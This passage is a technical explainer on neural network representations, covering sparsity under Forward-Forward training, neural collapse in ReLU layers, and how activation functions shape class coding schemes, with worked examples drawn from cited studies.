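Activity becomes sparser for the positive input but denser for the negative input, because the update mainly weakens the neuron that responded most strongly to the negative input. Whether activity becomes sparser for both kinds of input in a real network depends on the data.

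### How often real images meet the conditions

Yang first passed the 60,000 MNIST training images through an untrained layer of 128 neurons, in batches of 128. The first condition held for 59,993 of them. It held less often in smaller batches, probably because activity summed over many images is spread more evenly across the neurons than activity on one image. When a similar amount is subtracted from every neuron, the weakly active ones lose the largest fraction of their activity.

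Yang then trained a layer of 2,000 neurons to lower goodness on every image. Over two passes through the data, the share of images whose activity became sparser at each step fell. Yang attributes the decline to the layer having gone completely silent on many images, so their activity could not become sparser.

The third test used Forward-Forward training itself, for five passes through the data. At most steps, activity became sparser on more than half of the positive copies and more than half of the negative copies in the batch. The proportion that met the second condition followed the same trend as the proportion that became sparser, but the two did not match exactly, which Yang writes may need further investigation.

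These results support the theory, but average sparsity can fall even when activity becomes sparser for most inputs at each step. If 60% of the inputs gained 0.001 in Hoyer score and the other 40% lost 0.002, the average would fall. The measured sparsity of fully trained networks is better evidence that the small changes add up to sparser activity.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems describe one layer and one step at a time. Their proof assumes that no neuron crosses zero during the step, so they don't cover a neuron switching off, which is the event that matters most for sparsity in a ReLU layer.

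Yang does not explain why most real images meet the second condition. One of Yang's suggestions is to use the fact that a positive copy and its negative copy differ in only two pixels, so an update based on that pair changes each neuron's weighted sum by nearly the same amount on both. The sum rises on both copies for neurons that respond more strongly to the correct label and falls on both for those that respond more strongly to the wrong label. If the increases went mainly to neurons that were already strongly active, both copies would become sparser, but nobody has yet derived this from the properties of the images.

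The networks that Tosato and colleagues trained also differ from Yang's layer in having biases and in learning with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Their logarithmic loss gives more weight to pairs in which the negative copy has the higher goodness. Early in training, when positive and negative copies are about equally active on average, this shifts the average update towards lower activity. Yang's loss weights all pairs equally, so it lacks this additional pressure.

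The theorems also don't predict which class a neuron will respond to, because the goodness function treats all the neurons in a layer alike. Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, describe Hinton's version as a classifier in which every hidden neuron has the same fixed output weight. They contrast it with a later variant, channel-wise competitive Forward-Forward, which divides each layer into one block per class and uses each block's average activity as the evidence for its class. The designer decides which neurons serve which class in that variant, whereas in Hinton's version the assignment has to come from the random initial weights and the training data.

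Pressure towards sparsity is not enough to give each class its own neurons, so the separation between classes needs a separate explanation. Tosato and colleagues trained an ordinary cross-entropy network with an L1 penalty on its hidden activity. Its first layer had a sparsity score of 0.97 on MNIST, slightly above the Forward-Forward network's 0.92. Yet the ensembles for every pair of digits shared some neurons, whereas the Forward-Forward ensembles shared none.

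### Negative biases and negative weights

Tosato and colleagues looked for the cause of the inactivity in the trained weights and biases. From the second hidden layer onwards, a neuron's inputs are the ReLU outputs of the previous layer, which are never negative, so positive weights can only raise the weighted sum and negative weights can only lower it. A negative bias lowers the sum by the same amount on every input. The table gives their measurements for the second hidden layer on MNIST, alongside its sparsity.

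| Model | Mean bias | Average share of positive weights | Hoyer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF (layer by layer, goodness) | −1.66 | 68.8% | 0.81 |
| BP/FF (backpropagation, goodness) | −0.017 | 44.5% | 0.75 |
| BP (backpropagation, cross-entropy) | 0.003 | 52.3% | 0.19 |

Most of the weights in FF are positive, so the neurons' inactivity probably comes from the biases. A bias of −1.66 is large in this network because each activation vector has length 1 when it reaches the next layer. The inputs' contribution to a neuron's sum cannot exceed the length of the neuron's weight vector, so a neuron with this bias can fire only if that length is more than 1.66.

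In BP/FF, the biases are close to zero, so the weights must keep neurons silent. The neurons form two groups, one with mostly positive weights and one with mostly negative weights. A neuron in the second group stays silent unless the input is concentrated on its few positive connections. BP has neither strongly negative biases nor a group of neurons with mostly negative weights.

The biases differ in the same way on the other datasets. Across all layers and datasets, the mean bias ranges from −0.31 to −1.86 in FF and from −0.001 to −0.071 in BP/FF. These figures come from a single training run per model and dataset.

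The training settings differed between FF and BP/FF, which complicates the comparison. On MNIST, FF used a learning rate 100 times that of BP/FF and made four times as many passes through the data, so its biases had more opportunity to move. On SVHN and CIFAR10, FF trained for five times as long, but the learning rates were equal. The mean biases were still between −0.40 and −0.96 in FF and no lower than −0.033 in BP/FF, so the learning rate alone cannot explain the difference.

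The measurements are also correlational. Tosato and colleagues write only that the negative biases "might explain" the sparsity of FF. Setting the biases of a trained network to zero and measuring its sparsity again would be a more direct test.

If the biases are responsible, Yang's theorems omit an important part of how FF becomes sparse. A bias works like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so when training lowers it, the neuron becomes less active on all inputs, even those unlike the inputs that caused the change. Yang's layer has no biases and can silence neurons only through its weights. In this respect it is closer to BP/FF, even though BP/FF does not learn layer by layer.

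### Changing the goodness function

*Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) points out that no one had derived the use of squared activations as the measure of goodness, and that researchers had been searching for alternatives by trial and error. Some of these alternatives should affect sparsity differently.

The L1 norm, the simplest example, has the same gradient for every active neuron, however strongly it fires. For a single input with activations (1.0, 0.5, 0.2), lowering L1 goodness might subtract 0.1 from each neuron and leave (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). This would raise the Hoyer score from 0.32 to 0.43, whereas lowering squared goodness on that input alone would leave the score unchanged. But raising L1 goodness has the opposite effect, so the outcome of Forward-Forward training is again hard to predict.

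Tosato and colleagues tried both norms. Their Hoyer scores on MNIST were as follows.

| Model | Goodness | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | L2 norm | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| FF | L1 norm | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| BP/FF | L2 norm | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| BP/FF | L1 norm | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

With the L1 norm, the second FF layer became much less sparse, and its average ensemble grew from about 5% to 20% of the neurons. All three BP/FF layers became sparser. The L1 experiments also used different learning rates, and FF trained for 300 passes instead of 1,200. The table shows that sparsity depends on the training setup, but it does not separate the effect of the goodness function from that of the other settings. Tosato and colleagues list both as possible influences on sparsity.

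Some of the sparsity under squared goodness may come from dead neurons. *DeeperForward* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that squared goodness combined with length normalisation leads to deactivated neurons, which mainly limits the method to shallow networks. According to *HCL-FF* (2026), *DeeperForward* redefined goodness as the mean activation to reduce this problem, changed the normalisation, and trained a 17-layer convolutional network. In a ReLU layer, the mean activation is the L1 norm divided by the number of neurons. The lower sparsity of FF with L1 goodness would fit with fewer dead neurons, but the rise in BP/FF would not. Counting the neurons that never fire would show how much they contribute to the sparsity in each case.

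Another approach is to include a sparsity penalty in the goodness function. Shah and Tripathi (2025), in *In Search of Goodness*, compared 21 functions, including squared activity minus a multiple of the L1 norm. On CIFAR10 this function had the highest accuracy, 43.8%, compared with 39.6% for squared activity alone. On MNIST and FashionMNIST the gains were below one percentage point, and on STL-10, another set of colour photographs, accuracy was slightly lower. Shah and Tripathi attribute the CIFAR10 result to sparsity but measured only accuracy and energy use. The penalty reverses on negative copies, because training lowers their goodness and one way to do that is to increase the L1 norm, which favours denser activity.

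Another reason for caution about this benchmark is that six of the other functions have the same accuracy as squared activity, to four decimal places, on all four datasets. One of them divides the activations by their length before summing the squares. The result is always almost exactly 1, so it should give the layer almost nothing to learn from. The identical scores suggest that some of the functions did not work as intended in the code.

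*Selectivity and Shape in the Design of Forward-Forward Goodness Functions* (Akkuş, Kocabay and colleagues, 2026) argues that ReLU already makes squared goodness somewhat selective, because silent neurons add nothing to the sum, whereas smoother activation functions leave many small values that dilute it. The paper's results only partly support this. With squared goodness, replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, lowered accuracy on MNIST from 88.8% to 77.9% but raised it on FashionMNIST from 56.4% to 61.4%.

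Akkuş and colleagues also tested "top-k" goodness, the average activation of the most active 2% of neurons (40 in a layer of 2,000). It reached 79.0% accuracy on FashionMNIST. This is far above their result for squared goodness but below the 84.9% that Tosato and colleagues obtained with ordinary Forward-Forward training, so much of the improvement may reflect a weak baseline. Akkuş and colleagues suggest that top-k goodness leads different classes to recruit different neurons, but their evidence is accuracy, which does not show how many neurons are active or which classes those neurons respond to.

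A goodness function that counts only 40 neurons can still leave more than 40 active, because the other 1,960 receive no gradient on that input and so are not pushed towards zero. Excess kurtosis, the most accurate of the goodness functions tested without extra label inputs, is more directly linked to sparsity. It is high when a few neurons fire far above the layer's average, and multiplying all the activations by the same number does not change it. Training should therefore favour concentrated activity on positive copies and more even activity on negative ones. Comparing Hoyer scores for the two kinds of copy would test this.

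## Why can ordinary training give each class its own neurons?

The cross-entropy networks that Tosato and colleagues trained for comparison had dense hidden layers. But under other conditions, ordinary training without a goodness function can produce hidden layers in which no neuron fires for more than one class. The explanation starts with a property of non-negative numbers.

### Orthogonal class means leave no shared neurons

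Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if their dot product a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ is zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so no term can be negative, and the sum is zero only if every term is zero. If two vectors of ReLU outputs are orthogonal, no neuron is positive in both.

The same holds for class means, the average activation vectors of each class. If two class means are orthogonal, no neuron has a positive average for both classes. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so a neuron with a zero average for a class outputs zero on every image in that average. If all the class means are mutually orthogonal, each neuron fires for at most one class, and every live neuron has a class selectivity index of 1.

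Here is an example with three classes and six neurons.

| Class mean | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If neuron 4 also averaged 0.1 for class A, the dot product of A and B would rise to 0.1, and no other neuron could cancel the increase. Negative activations would make cancellation easy. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, although both neurons respond to both classes.

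Class means that are only nearly orthogonal give a weaker guarantee. Suppose 50 neurons fire only for class A, 50 fire only for class B, and one fires for both, all at the same strength. The cosine between the two class means is 1/51, or about 0.02, yet the shared neuron does not distinguish between the classes.

### Neural collapse in a ReLU layer

Training often continues after a classifier labels all its training images correctly. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho showed that during this phase the last hidden layer tends towards a simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse. The activation vectors of each class concentrate around the class mean. After subtraction of the global mean (the average over all classes), the class means have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. The output layer's weights line up with these centred means.

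This arrangement of class means is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. With K classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/(K − 1), so the means of three classes are 120 degrees apart. Two ReLU vectors cannot be more than 90 degrees apart, because their dot product cannot be negative. Their widest possible arrangement is an orthogonal frame, in which all the class means have the same length and are at right angles to each other.

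Subtracting the global mean turns an orthogonal frame into an equiangular one. For example, if the class means are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their global mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the first centred vector is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The cosine between any two centred vectors is −1/2, so they are 120 degrees apart.

But the class means (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) give the same centred vectors. In a layer with these means, every neuron fires for every class and has a selectivity index of only 1/3. A network can therefore show neural collapse on the usual, centred measure even when all its neurons are shared between classes.

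A penalty on large activations can remove the shared activity. In the last example, all three neurons have a shared activity of 1. If the output weights equal the centred class means, removing this shared activity doesn't change the outputs, but it lowers the penalty by reducing the squared length of each class mean from 6 to 1.

Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, studied this mathematically using the unconstrained features model, a common simplification that treats the activations for each training image as numbers the optimiser can choose freely. Their loss was the squared error plus penalties on the squared weights and activations. If the output layer has no bias, every optimal solution has orthogonal class means, even without a ReLU. But without a ReLU, the means can have negative entries, so one neuron can still respond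 to many classes.

Tirer and Bruna then added a layer of weights followed by a ReLU. The optimal class means are again orthogonal, and because they are now non-negative, each neuron is active for at most one class. The proof also assumes that the ReLU leaves the nuclear norm of the activation matrix (the sum of its singular values) unchanged. This assumption held in all their numerical experiments.

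Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for cross-entropy in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*. If the features can take any non-negative values and both weights and features are penalised, every optimal solution has orthogonal class means, even when some classes have more training images than others. A class with too few images relative to the strength of the penalties has a mean of zero, so it gets no neurons.

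They also trained real networks, including ResNet18 and another standard image model, VGG11, on unbalanced subsets of four image datasets. The last hidden layer moved towards the predicted arrangement as training progressed. Like the theory, these experiments included an explicit penalty on the features, so they are weaker evidence about training without one.

The simplification ignores the images, and it identifies the best solutions without showing that training reaches them. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) therefore treats the model with free non-negative features as a first step towards understanding real shallow networks. Without penalties, the model also has infinitely many perfect solutions, many of which show no collapse. In a small simulation of this case, *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) found that gradient descent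 ended closer to neural collapse when the initial values were smaller.

### The assumptions of Min, Zhu and Vidal

In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks for Orthogonally Separable Data*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) replace the freely chosen features with a ReLU layer that receives real inputs. Their network has one hidden layer and no biases. They train it without a penalty, using cross-entropy or, for two classes, a logistic or exponential loss. They use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

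They assume that the data are orthogonally separable, meaning that any two inputs have a positive cosine similarity if they are from the same class and a negative one if they are not. They also assume a small, balanced initialisation, in which all the initial weights are proportional to a tiny number ε and each neuron's incoming weight vector has the same length as its outgoing one.

### The early phase: neurons choose a class

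While the weights are tiny, the network's outputs are close to zero for every input. The neurons barely affect each other through the loss, so each one changes almost independently. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the direction of neuron j's incoming weights moves towards

sign(vⱼ) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

where vⱼ is the neuron's output weight, yᵢ is the label of input xᵢ, and the sum covers only the inputs that currently activate the neuron. A neuron with a positive output weight therefore turns towards the positive inputs that activate it and away from the negative ones.

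As an example, the positive input P = (1, 0.2) and the negative input N = (−1, 0.2) have a cosine similarity of −0.92. The table tracks two neurons with positive output weights.

| Initial direction | Fires for | Moves towards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 1) | P and N | P − N = (2, 0) | stops firing for N, then lines up with P |
| (−1, 0) | N only | −N = (1, −0.2) | stops firing for N before it can fire for P, and dies |

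*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) shows why this works for a whole dataset. Once a neuron with a positive output weight fires for a positive input, it keeps firing for that input, and once it is silent on a negative input, it stays silent. This is because orthogonal separability guarantees that, when an input is about to switch the neuron on or off, the combined effect of the training data pushes the neuron towards firing if the input is positive and towards silence if it is negative. Each neuron can therefore change its response at most once per input, and it ends up firing either for all the positive inputs and no negative ones, or for nothing at all. For neurons with negative output weights, the roles of the positive and negative inputs are swapped.

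A neuron that initially fires for at least one input of its own class will specialise rather than die. With random initial weights, each neuron has at least a one-half chance of starting this way, so even a moderately wide layer will almost certainly have specialised neurons for both classes.

The initial weights must be small so that the neurons finish turning before they grow large. The time a neuron takes to turn does not depend on the initial weight scale ε. The neuron's length grows roughly exponentially, so the time it takes to become large is proportional to log(1/ε). Reducing ε therefore gives the neurons more time to turn while the outputs are still negligible.

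The proof requires extremely small weights. For n training inputs, h neurons and a minimum separation μ (the smallest cosine within a class or, if smaller, the smallest negative cosine between classes, ignoring the sign), ε must be of the order of

(1/√h) × exp(−(n/√μ) × log n)

With 100 inputs, μ = 0.1 and all unstated constants set to 1, the exponential is about 10⁻⁶³², which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. Weights this small are sufficient, but much larger weights also worked in the experiments.

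### The late phase: images of a class line up

After the early phase, each group of neurons responds to only one class, so the loss splits into a separate part for each group. All the live neurons in a group fire for every training input of their class, so the ReLU has no effect on those inputs and the group behaves like a linear network.

The weights then grow without limit, but their directions settle. All the neurons in the group for class k approach the same direction uₖ, the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest projection among the class's inputs as large as possible. The theorem of Min, Zhu and Vidal describes the limit of the weights after rescaling them to a fixed overall size.

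- The activation vectors of a class all point in one direction, although their lengths can differ. In the earlier example with six neurons, one image of class A might produce (2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0) and another (1, 0.5, 1, 0, 0, 0).
- The class means are orthogonal, so each neuron serves at most one class.
- The output weights line up with the class means after subtraction of the global mean, up to differences in scale between the classes.

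These neurons are specialised in both their weights and their activity. But all the neurons in a group compute the same function of the input, each multiplied by a different constant. A class with 50 neurons therefore has 50 scaled copies of one detector, rather than separate detectors for different parts of the image. The guarantee covers only the training data, so a new image could activate neurons from the wrong group.

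### More than two classes

For two classes, almost any random initialisation has the shape the theorem requires. With more classes, the theorem requires each neuron to favour one class from the start, in both its incoming and its outgoing weights. With ten classes, the cosine between a neuron's outgoing weights and the ideal direction for its class must be at least 0.94, which is very unlikely for random weights. The multi-class theorem therefore assumes part of the specialisation it is meant to explain. Min, Zhu and Vidal point out that one could meet this requirement by copying the initial weights from randomly chosen training inputs and their labels.

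The multi-class data must also satisfy a stricter condition than orthogonal separability:

X²max / (X²min × μ_d × μ_s²) < 2K − 3

X_max and X_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest inputs, μ_s is the smallest cosine allowed within a class, and −μ_d is the largest cosine allowed between classes. Since K vectors cannot all have pairwise cosines below −1/(K − 1), μ_d is at most 1/9 for ten classes. Even if all the inputs have the same length, the condition requires a cosine above 0.73 between any two images of the same class. Two photographs of cats, or two handwritten sevens, are usually much less alike than that. Min, Zhu and Vidal believe the condition is an artefact of their proof and unnecessary in practice.

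### Experiments on real images

Pixel values are never negative, so two raw greyscale images cannot have a negative cosine. Both studies subtracted the average image from their MNIST digits first. Afterwards, two images usually had a positive cosine if they showed the same digit and a negative one if they did not, so the data were approximately separable.

Min, Mallada and Vidal trained 50 hidden neurons to distinguish images of zeros from images of ones, with initial weights of around one millionth. The neurons aligned well with their classes after about 2,000 steps, while the loss was still high, but the alignment weakened when the loss began to fall. The researchers suggest that this happened because real digits are not perfectly separable, so some neurons also have to help fit images of the other class. If they are right, specialisation on real data can be strongest before the network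 has learned to classify well.

Min, Zhu and Vidal trained a network of the same width on images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, with initial weights of around 0.001. They assigned each neuron to a digit by its output weights, and the average incoming weights of each group resembled the average image of its digit. Three principal components, the directions that capture the most variation, reproduced the hidden activity with an error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the original images. The result fits the prediction of one direction per class, even though the experiment did not use a balanced initialisation. However, averaging the weights can hide individual neurons that respond to two digits.

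They also tested deeper networks by replacing the final layer of ResNet18 and ResNet50 with a ReLU layer of 1,000 neurons and a new output layer. They trained these networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 from a standard initialisation. Adding RMSNorm, which rescales each activation vector to a fixed length, before the new layers made the activity within each class line up much more closely. The theorem had suggested that normalisation might help, because it allows activation vectors within a class to differ only in length, and RMSNorm removes that difference. However, activity can line up within each class even when different classes share neurons.

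### Why a cross-entropy network can still be dense

The networks that Tosato and colleagues trained with cross-entropy did not give each digit its own neurons. If each neuron in a layer of 1,000 were active for at most one of the ten digits, the average image could activate at most about 100 neurons, since the digits are about equally common. The measured Hoyer scores imply that the average image activated at least about 480, 660 and 600 neurons in the three layers.

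This does not contradict the theorem, because its assumptions do not hold for these networks. They have three hidden layers, while the theorem assumes one. The second and third layers receive ReLU outputs, so inputs from different classes cannot have the negative cosines that the theorem requires. *Compressive Sensing*, a survey from August 2026, describes extending the early-alignment results to ReLU networks with more than two layers of weights as "widely open".

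The networks also have biases, which in effect add 1 to the dot product of every pair of inputs. Min, Zhu and Vidal's result still applies if the dot products between inputs from different classes remain negative, which is more likely when the inputs have large norms.

These differences may have caused the dense activity. Initial weights that were too large and images that were not centred may also have contributed, but all of these explanations are inferences. With larger initial weights, a network can fit its training data while its neurons barely change direction, so they never specialise by class. The software library PyTorch by default draws the weights of a layer with 784 inputs from the range −0.036 to 0.036, a far larger scale than one millionth. Retraining the same networks with centred images and smaller initial weights, one change at a time, would test the last two explanations.

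Another possible reason the digits share neurons is the lack of a penalty on activity, since the results for freely chosen features depend on such a penalty. But adding one may not be enough in practice, because the digits still shared neurons in the L1-penalised network.

### Specialised layers need not be sparse

Even where the theorem applies, it does not limit how many neurons a class can use. The number depends on the initial weights and on how many neurons die. A separate, Bayesian theory does predict solutions in which only a few neurons represent each class. The table shows the Hoyer score of a perfectly specialised layer of 1,000 neurons if the classes divide the neurons equally and the neurons in each group are equally active.

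| Number of classes | Active neurons per image | Hoyer score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.30 |
| 3 | about 333 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.93 |

With two classes, the specialised layer is less sparse than an untrained one, which has a sparsity of about 0.45. With ten classes it reaches 0.71, still well below the 0.92 of the first Forward-Forward layer on MNIST. Giving each digit an equal share of the neurons would therefore not make a layer that sparse unless most of the neurons in each share were also inactive or only weakly active.

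## How does the activation function change the way neurons represent classes?

A ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number, so if the class means are orthogonal, no neuron is shared between classes. A linear neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged, which can be any number. A sigmoidal neuron has an S-shaped response with a minimum and a maximum. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) compared all three and found that networks with different activation functions divide the classes among their neurons differently, even on the same task.

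A neuron's "code" is the subset of classes that activate it. With three classes, a neuron with the code 1-1-0 fires for the first two but not the third. A layer's coding scheme is the collection of its neurons' codes.

### Networks that have to learn features

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky studied wide networks in which each output is a sum over the N neurons of the last hidden layer, divided by N:

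output = (1/N) × Σ aᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and aᵢ is its output weight. Suppose N is 500 and the weights and activations are all around 1 in size but unrelated. Most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about √500, or 22. Dividing by 500 gives an output of about 0.04. If the target is 1, the network can reach it only by making the activations line up with the output weights, so the hidden layer has to learn features of the task. Dividing by √N instead would give outputs of about 1 from random features, and the hidden layer would barely need to change, which researchers call the "lazy" regime.

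A network could also reach the target by increasing its output weights. To prevent this, van Meegen and Sompolinsky penalise large output weights more heavily as the training set grows. With one hidden layer, the penalty is proportional to the number of training examples.

Their theory assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of following one network through training. Settings that fail to fit the training data have almost no probability, and among those that fit, settings with smaller weights are more probable. The researchers calculated what a typical network from this distribution looks like when the width and the number of examples are both very large, then checked the answer by drawing samples on a computer.

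### Why similarity between inputs hides the code

Researchers often describe a layer by its kernel, the matrix of dot products between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. A large entry means that the layer responds similarly to the two inputs. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky point out that very different codes can produce the same kernel. The table compares two layers of 1,000 neurons that separate two classes, with every active neuron outputting 1.

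| | One neuron per class | Half the layer per class |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, same class | 1 | 500 |
| Dot product, different classes | 0 | 0 |
| Class selectivity index of live neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Hoyer score | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The second kernel is 500 times the first. Apart from this scale factor, the kernel is the same whether the layer has two working neurons or 1,000.

Rotating the activation vectors by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example with two features, hides the code more thoroughly. Responses of (1, 0) to class A and (0, 1) to class B become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to both classes, although all lengths and angles are unchanged. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare brain areas using dissimilarity matrices. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) notes that these matrices do not change when the neurons are reordered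 or the response patterns are rotated. Neural collapse is also defined by lengths and angles, so it still holds after any rotation, but a coding scheme is preserved only when the neurons are merely reordered.

The activation function determines whether a rotation affects the network. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains that if a linear layer is rotated, the next layer can reverse the rotation and produce the same outputs. A single linear neuron could therefore represent any feature. Rotation doesn't change a penalty on squared weights either, so the penalty doesn't favour one-class neurons in a linear network.

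A ReLU or sigmoid acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the weighted sums changes what the layer computes. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes a similar effect in the brain, where firing rates cannot be negative and activity uses energy. If two neurons encode two variables under these constraints, the best arrangement gives each neuron one variable. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares trained artificial networks using a rotation-sensitive measure, and finds that individual neurons' responses match across different architectures and training data more closely than chance would predict.

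### Three activation functions, three coding schemes

The main test is an artificial task with three classes. The inputs are all at right angles to one another, and their labels are random, with half in the first class and a quarter in each of the others. Inputs from the same class are no more alike than inputs from different classes, so any class structure in the hidden layer must come from the labels.

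| Activation function | Coding scheme | Which neurons carry the class information |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | analog | all of them, each responding to every class with a different strength |
| Sigmoidal | redundant | large groups, with the neurons in a group sharing one code |
| ReLU | sparse | a few strong neurons, each responding to one class |

In the linear network, each neuron's output weights follow a bell curve and determine how strongly the neuron responds to each class. These weights change from sample to sample, so no neuron has a lasting role. The hidden layer learns strong features, but the average prediction is exactly the same as in the lazy regime, where the features are random. Visible class structure in a layer therefore does not prove that learning it improved the network's average predictions.

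In the sigmoidal network, the codes depend on a seemingly unimportant training detail, the target output for the incorrect classes. The network has one output for each of the three classes, with a target of 1 for the correct class and a lower number for the other two. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky varied the lower number.

| Target for the wrong classes | Codes in the layer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-0-0, 0-1-0, 0-0-1, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
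| 0.3 | 1-0-0, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.4 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.5 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1, 1-1-1 |

Some neurons respond to a single class at 0.1, but none do at 0.4, even though the correct answer for every input is the same. A neuron with the code 1-1-0 has a class selectivity index of only 1/3, but together with the other groups it still identifies the class.

The shape of the sigmoid can matter too. In *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and Latham trained sigmoidal circuits to sort stimuli into two categories. Individual neurons became more category-selective in every circuit that learned the task. In some circuits, neurons that came to respond more to one category came to respond less to the other. In others, they came to respond more to both, and most neurons preferred the same category. The outcome depended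 on the neurons' threshold and gain (the steepness of the sigmoid), the learning rates and the number of stimuli.

In networks with two sigmoidal hidden layers, the neurons in the last hidden layer keep their codes from one sample to the next, but those in the first exchange codes. The overall pattern stays the same, so reordering the neurons of a late sample recovers the early one. A label such as "class 0 and class 1" for a first-layer neuron would therefore be correct for one sample and wrong for another, even though both networks solve the task in the same way.

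The ReLU network has three strong neurons, one for each class. The rest, which van Meegen and Sompolinsky call the bulk, respond similarly to all classes. Each strong neuron represents the same class throughout the sampling. In a network with two ReLU hidden layers, each layer has three such neurons, and the bulk of the second layer also carries a weak class signal.

### How one neuron can do the work of hundreds

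Because the output is divided by the number of neurons, N, an ordinary neuron contributes very little. In a network with 500 neurons, one with an activation of 1 and an output weight of 1 adds only 1/500 to the output. But if a ReLU neuron's activation and output weight are both about √500, or 22.4, their product is 500, so the neuron adds 1, which is the whole target.

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a sigmoidal neuron has an activation that never exceeds 1, so it would need an output weight of at least 500 to add 500 to an output. The square of that weight is 250,000. If 250 neurons contribute equally, each needs an output weight of only about 2, and the squares add up to about 1,000. The penalty on large weights therefore favours large groups of neurons.

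With ReLU, the penalty on squared weights doesn't favour one strong neuron over several weaker ones. One strong neuron can be replaced by four copies, each with half the activation and half the output weight. The copies' combined output equals the original's, and the total of the squared incoming and outgoing weights is also unchanged. Something else must therefore favour the single strong neuron. One possibility is that when three neurons produce all the output, the others can take almost any small weights, so many more of the possible networks have just a few strong neurons.

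### Sparse coding is not the same as sparse activity

In this theory, "sparse" means that few neurons carry class information, though many may be active. Suppose a ReLU layer of 500 neurons has three strong ones, and that the strong neuron for the input's class outputs 22.4 while the other two output 0. Suppose also that the remaining 497 behave like an untrained layer whose weighted sums have a standard deviation of 1. About 250 neurons are then active. The Hoyer score is 0.67, compared with 0.46 if all three strong neurons output 0, because the score gives so much weight to one very large activation.

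A layer with the opposite kind of code can have a similar Hoyer score. The earlier example, with 1,000 neurons divided equally among ten classes, scores 0.71. Every neuron there has a code and shares it with 99 others, so the scheme is redundant. The high Hoyer scores of Forward-Forward layers therefore do not measure how many of their neurons carry class information.

Averaging the class selectivity index over the layer can mislead in the other direction, by making a sparse code look like a layer with almost no selectivity. In a layer of 500 neurons, three with an index of 1 hardly affect the average.

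### Digits and photographs

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also used images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, with 100 training images and 100 neurons per hidden layer. The ReLU network again had three strong neurons, one per digit. Each also responded to its digit in new test images, and its weighted sum was negative for the other two digits. The linear and sigmoidal networks also kept their coding schemes on the test images, although the sigmoidal codes failed on some difficult digits.

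The networks had lower test errors than a standard predictor based on random features. Most of this advantage came from predictions varying less between sampled networks, not from better average predictions. The strong neurons show where the network stores class information, but they aren't evidence that it has learned a much better way to recognise digits.

Photographs were harder to classify. A sigmoidal network trained on 100 greyscale images from three CIFAR10 classes had clear codes on those images, but the codes disappeared on test images, where its predictions were almost random. A neuron can therefore respond perfectly to one class of training images without having learned to recognise that class. A larger sigmoidal network, trained on all 50,000 images and all ten classes, reached 45% accuracy, and its codes carried over to new images to varying degrees.

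### Why ordinary training rarely produces these codes

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky say their method differs from ordinary training in that it is equivalent to training for a long time with added noise, and its penalty on output weights grows with the dataset. Such penalties, known as weight decay, are common, but the researchers know of no common practice of scaling them this way. Training without noise also produced sparse or redundant codes, so they consider the scaling crucial.

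Their supplementary experiments complicate this explanation for ReLU. On the artificial task, noisy training first produced a code that was not sparse, which the penalty then gradually concentrated in three neurons. Without noise, the code also became sharper, but it remained less sparse from every starting point they tried. They suggest the network gets stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change improves. The scaled penalty may therefore be enough to produce class codes in ReLU networks, but noise seems to matter for concentrating them in so few neurons.

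The abstract of *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) reports the same three schemes, but no longer mentions that linear networks make the same average predictions as lazy ones. It adds that the responses to each input are "dominated by its class membership". In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, that description fits the few strong neurons much better than the rest.

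### ReLU networks that keep the structure of their inputs

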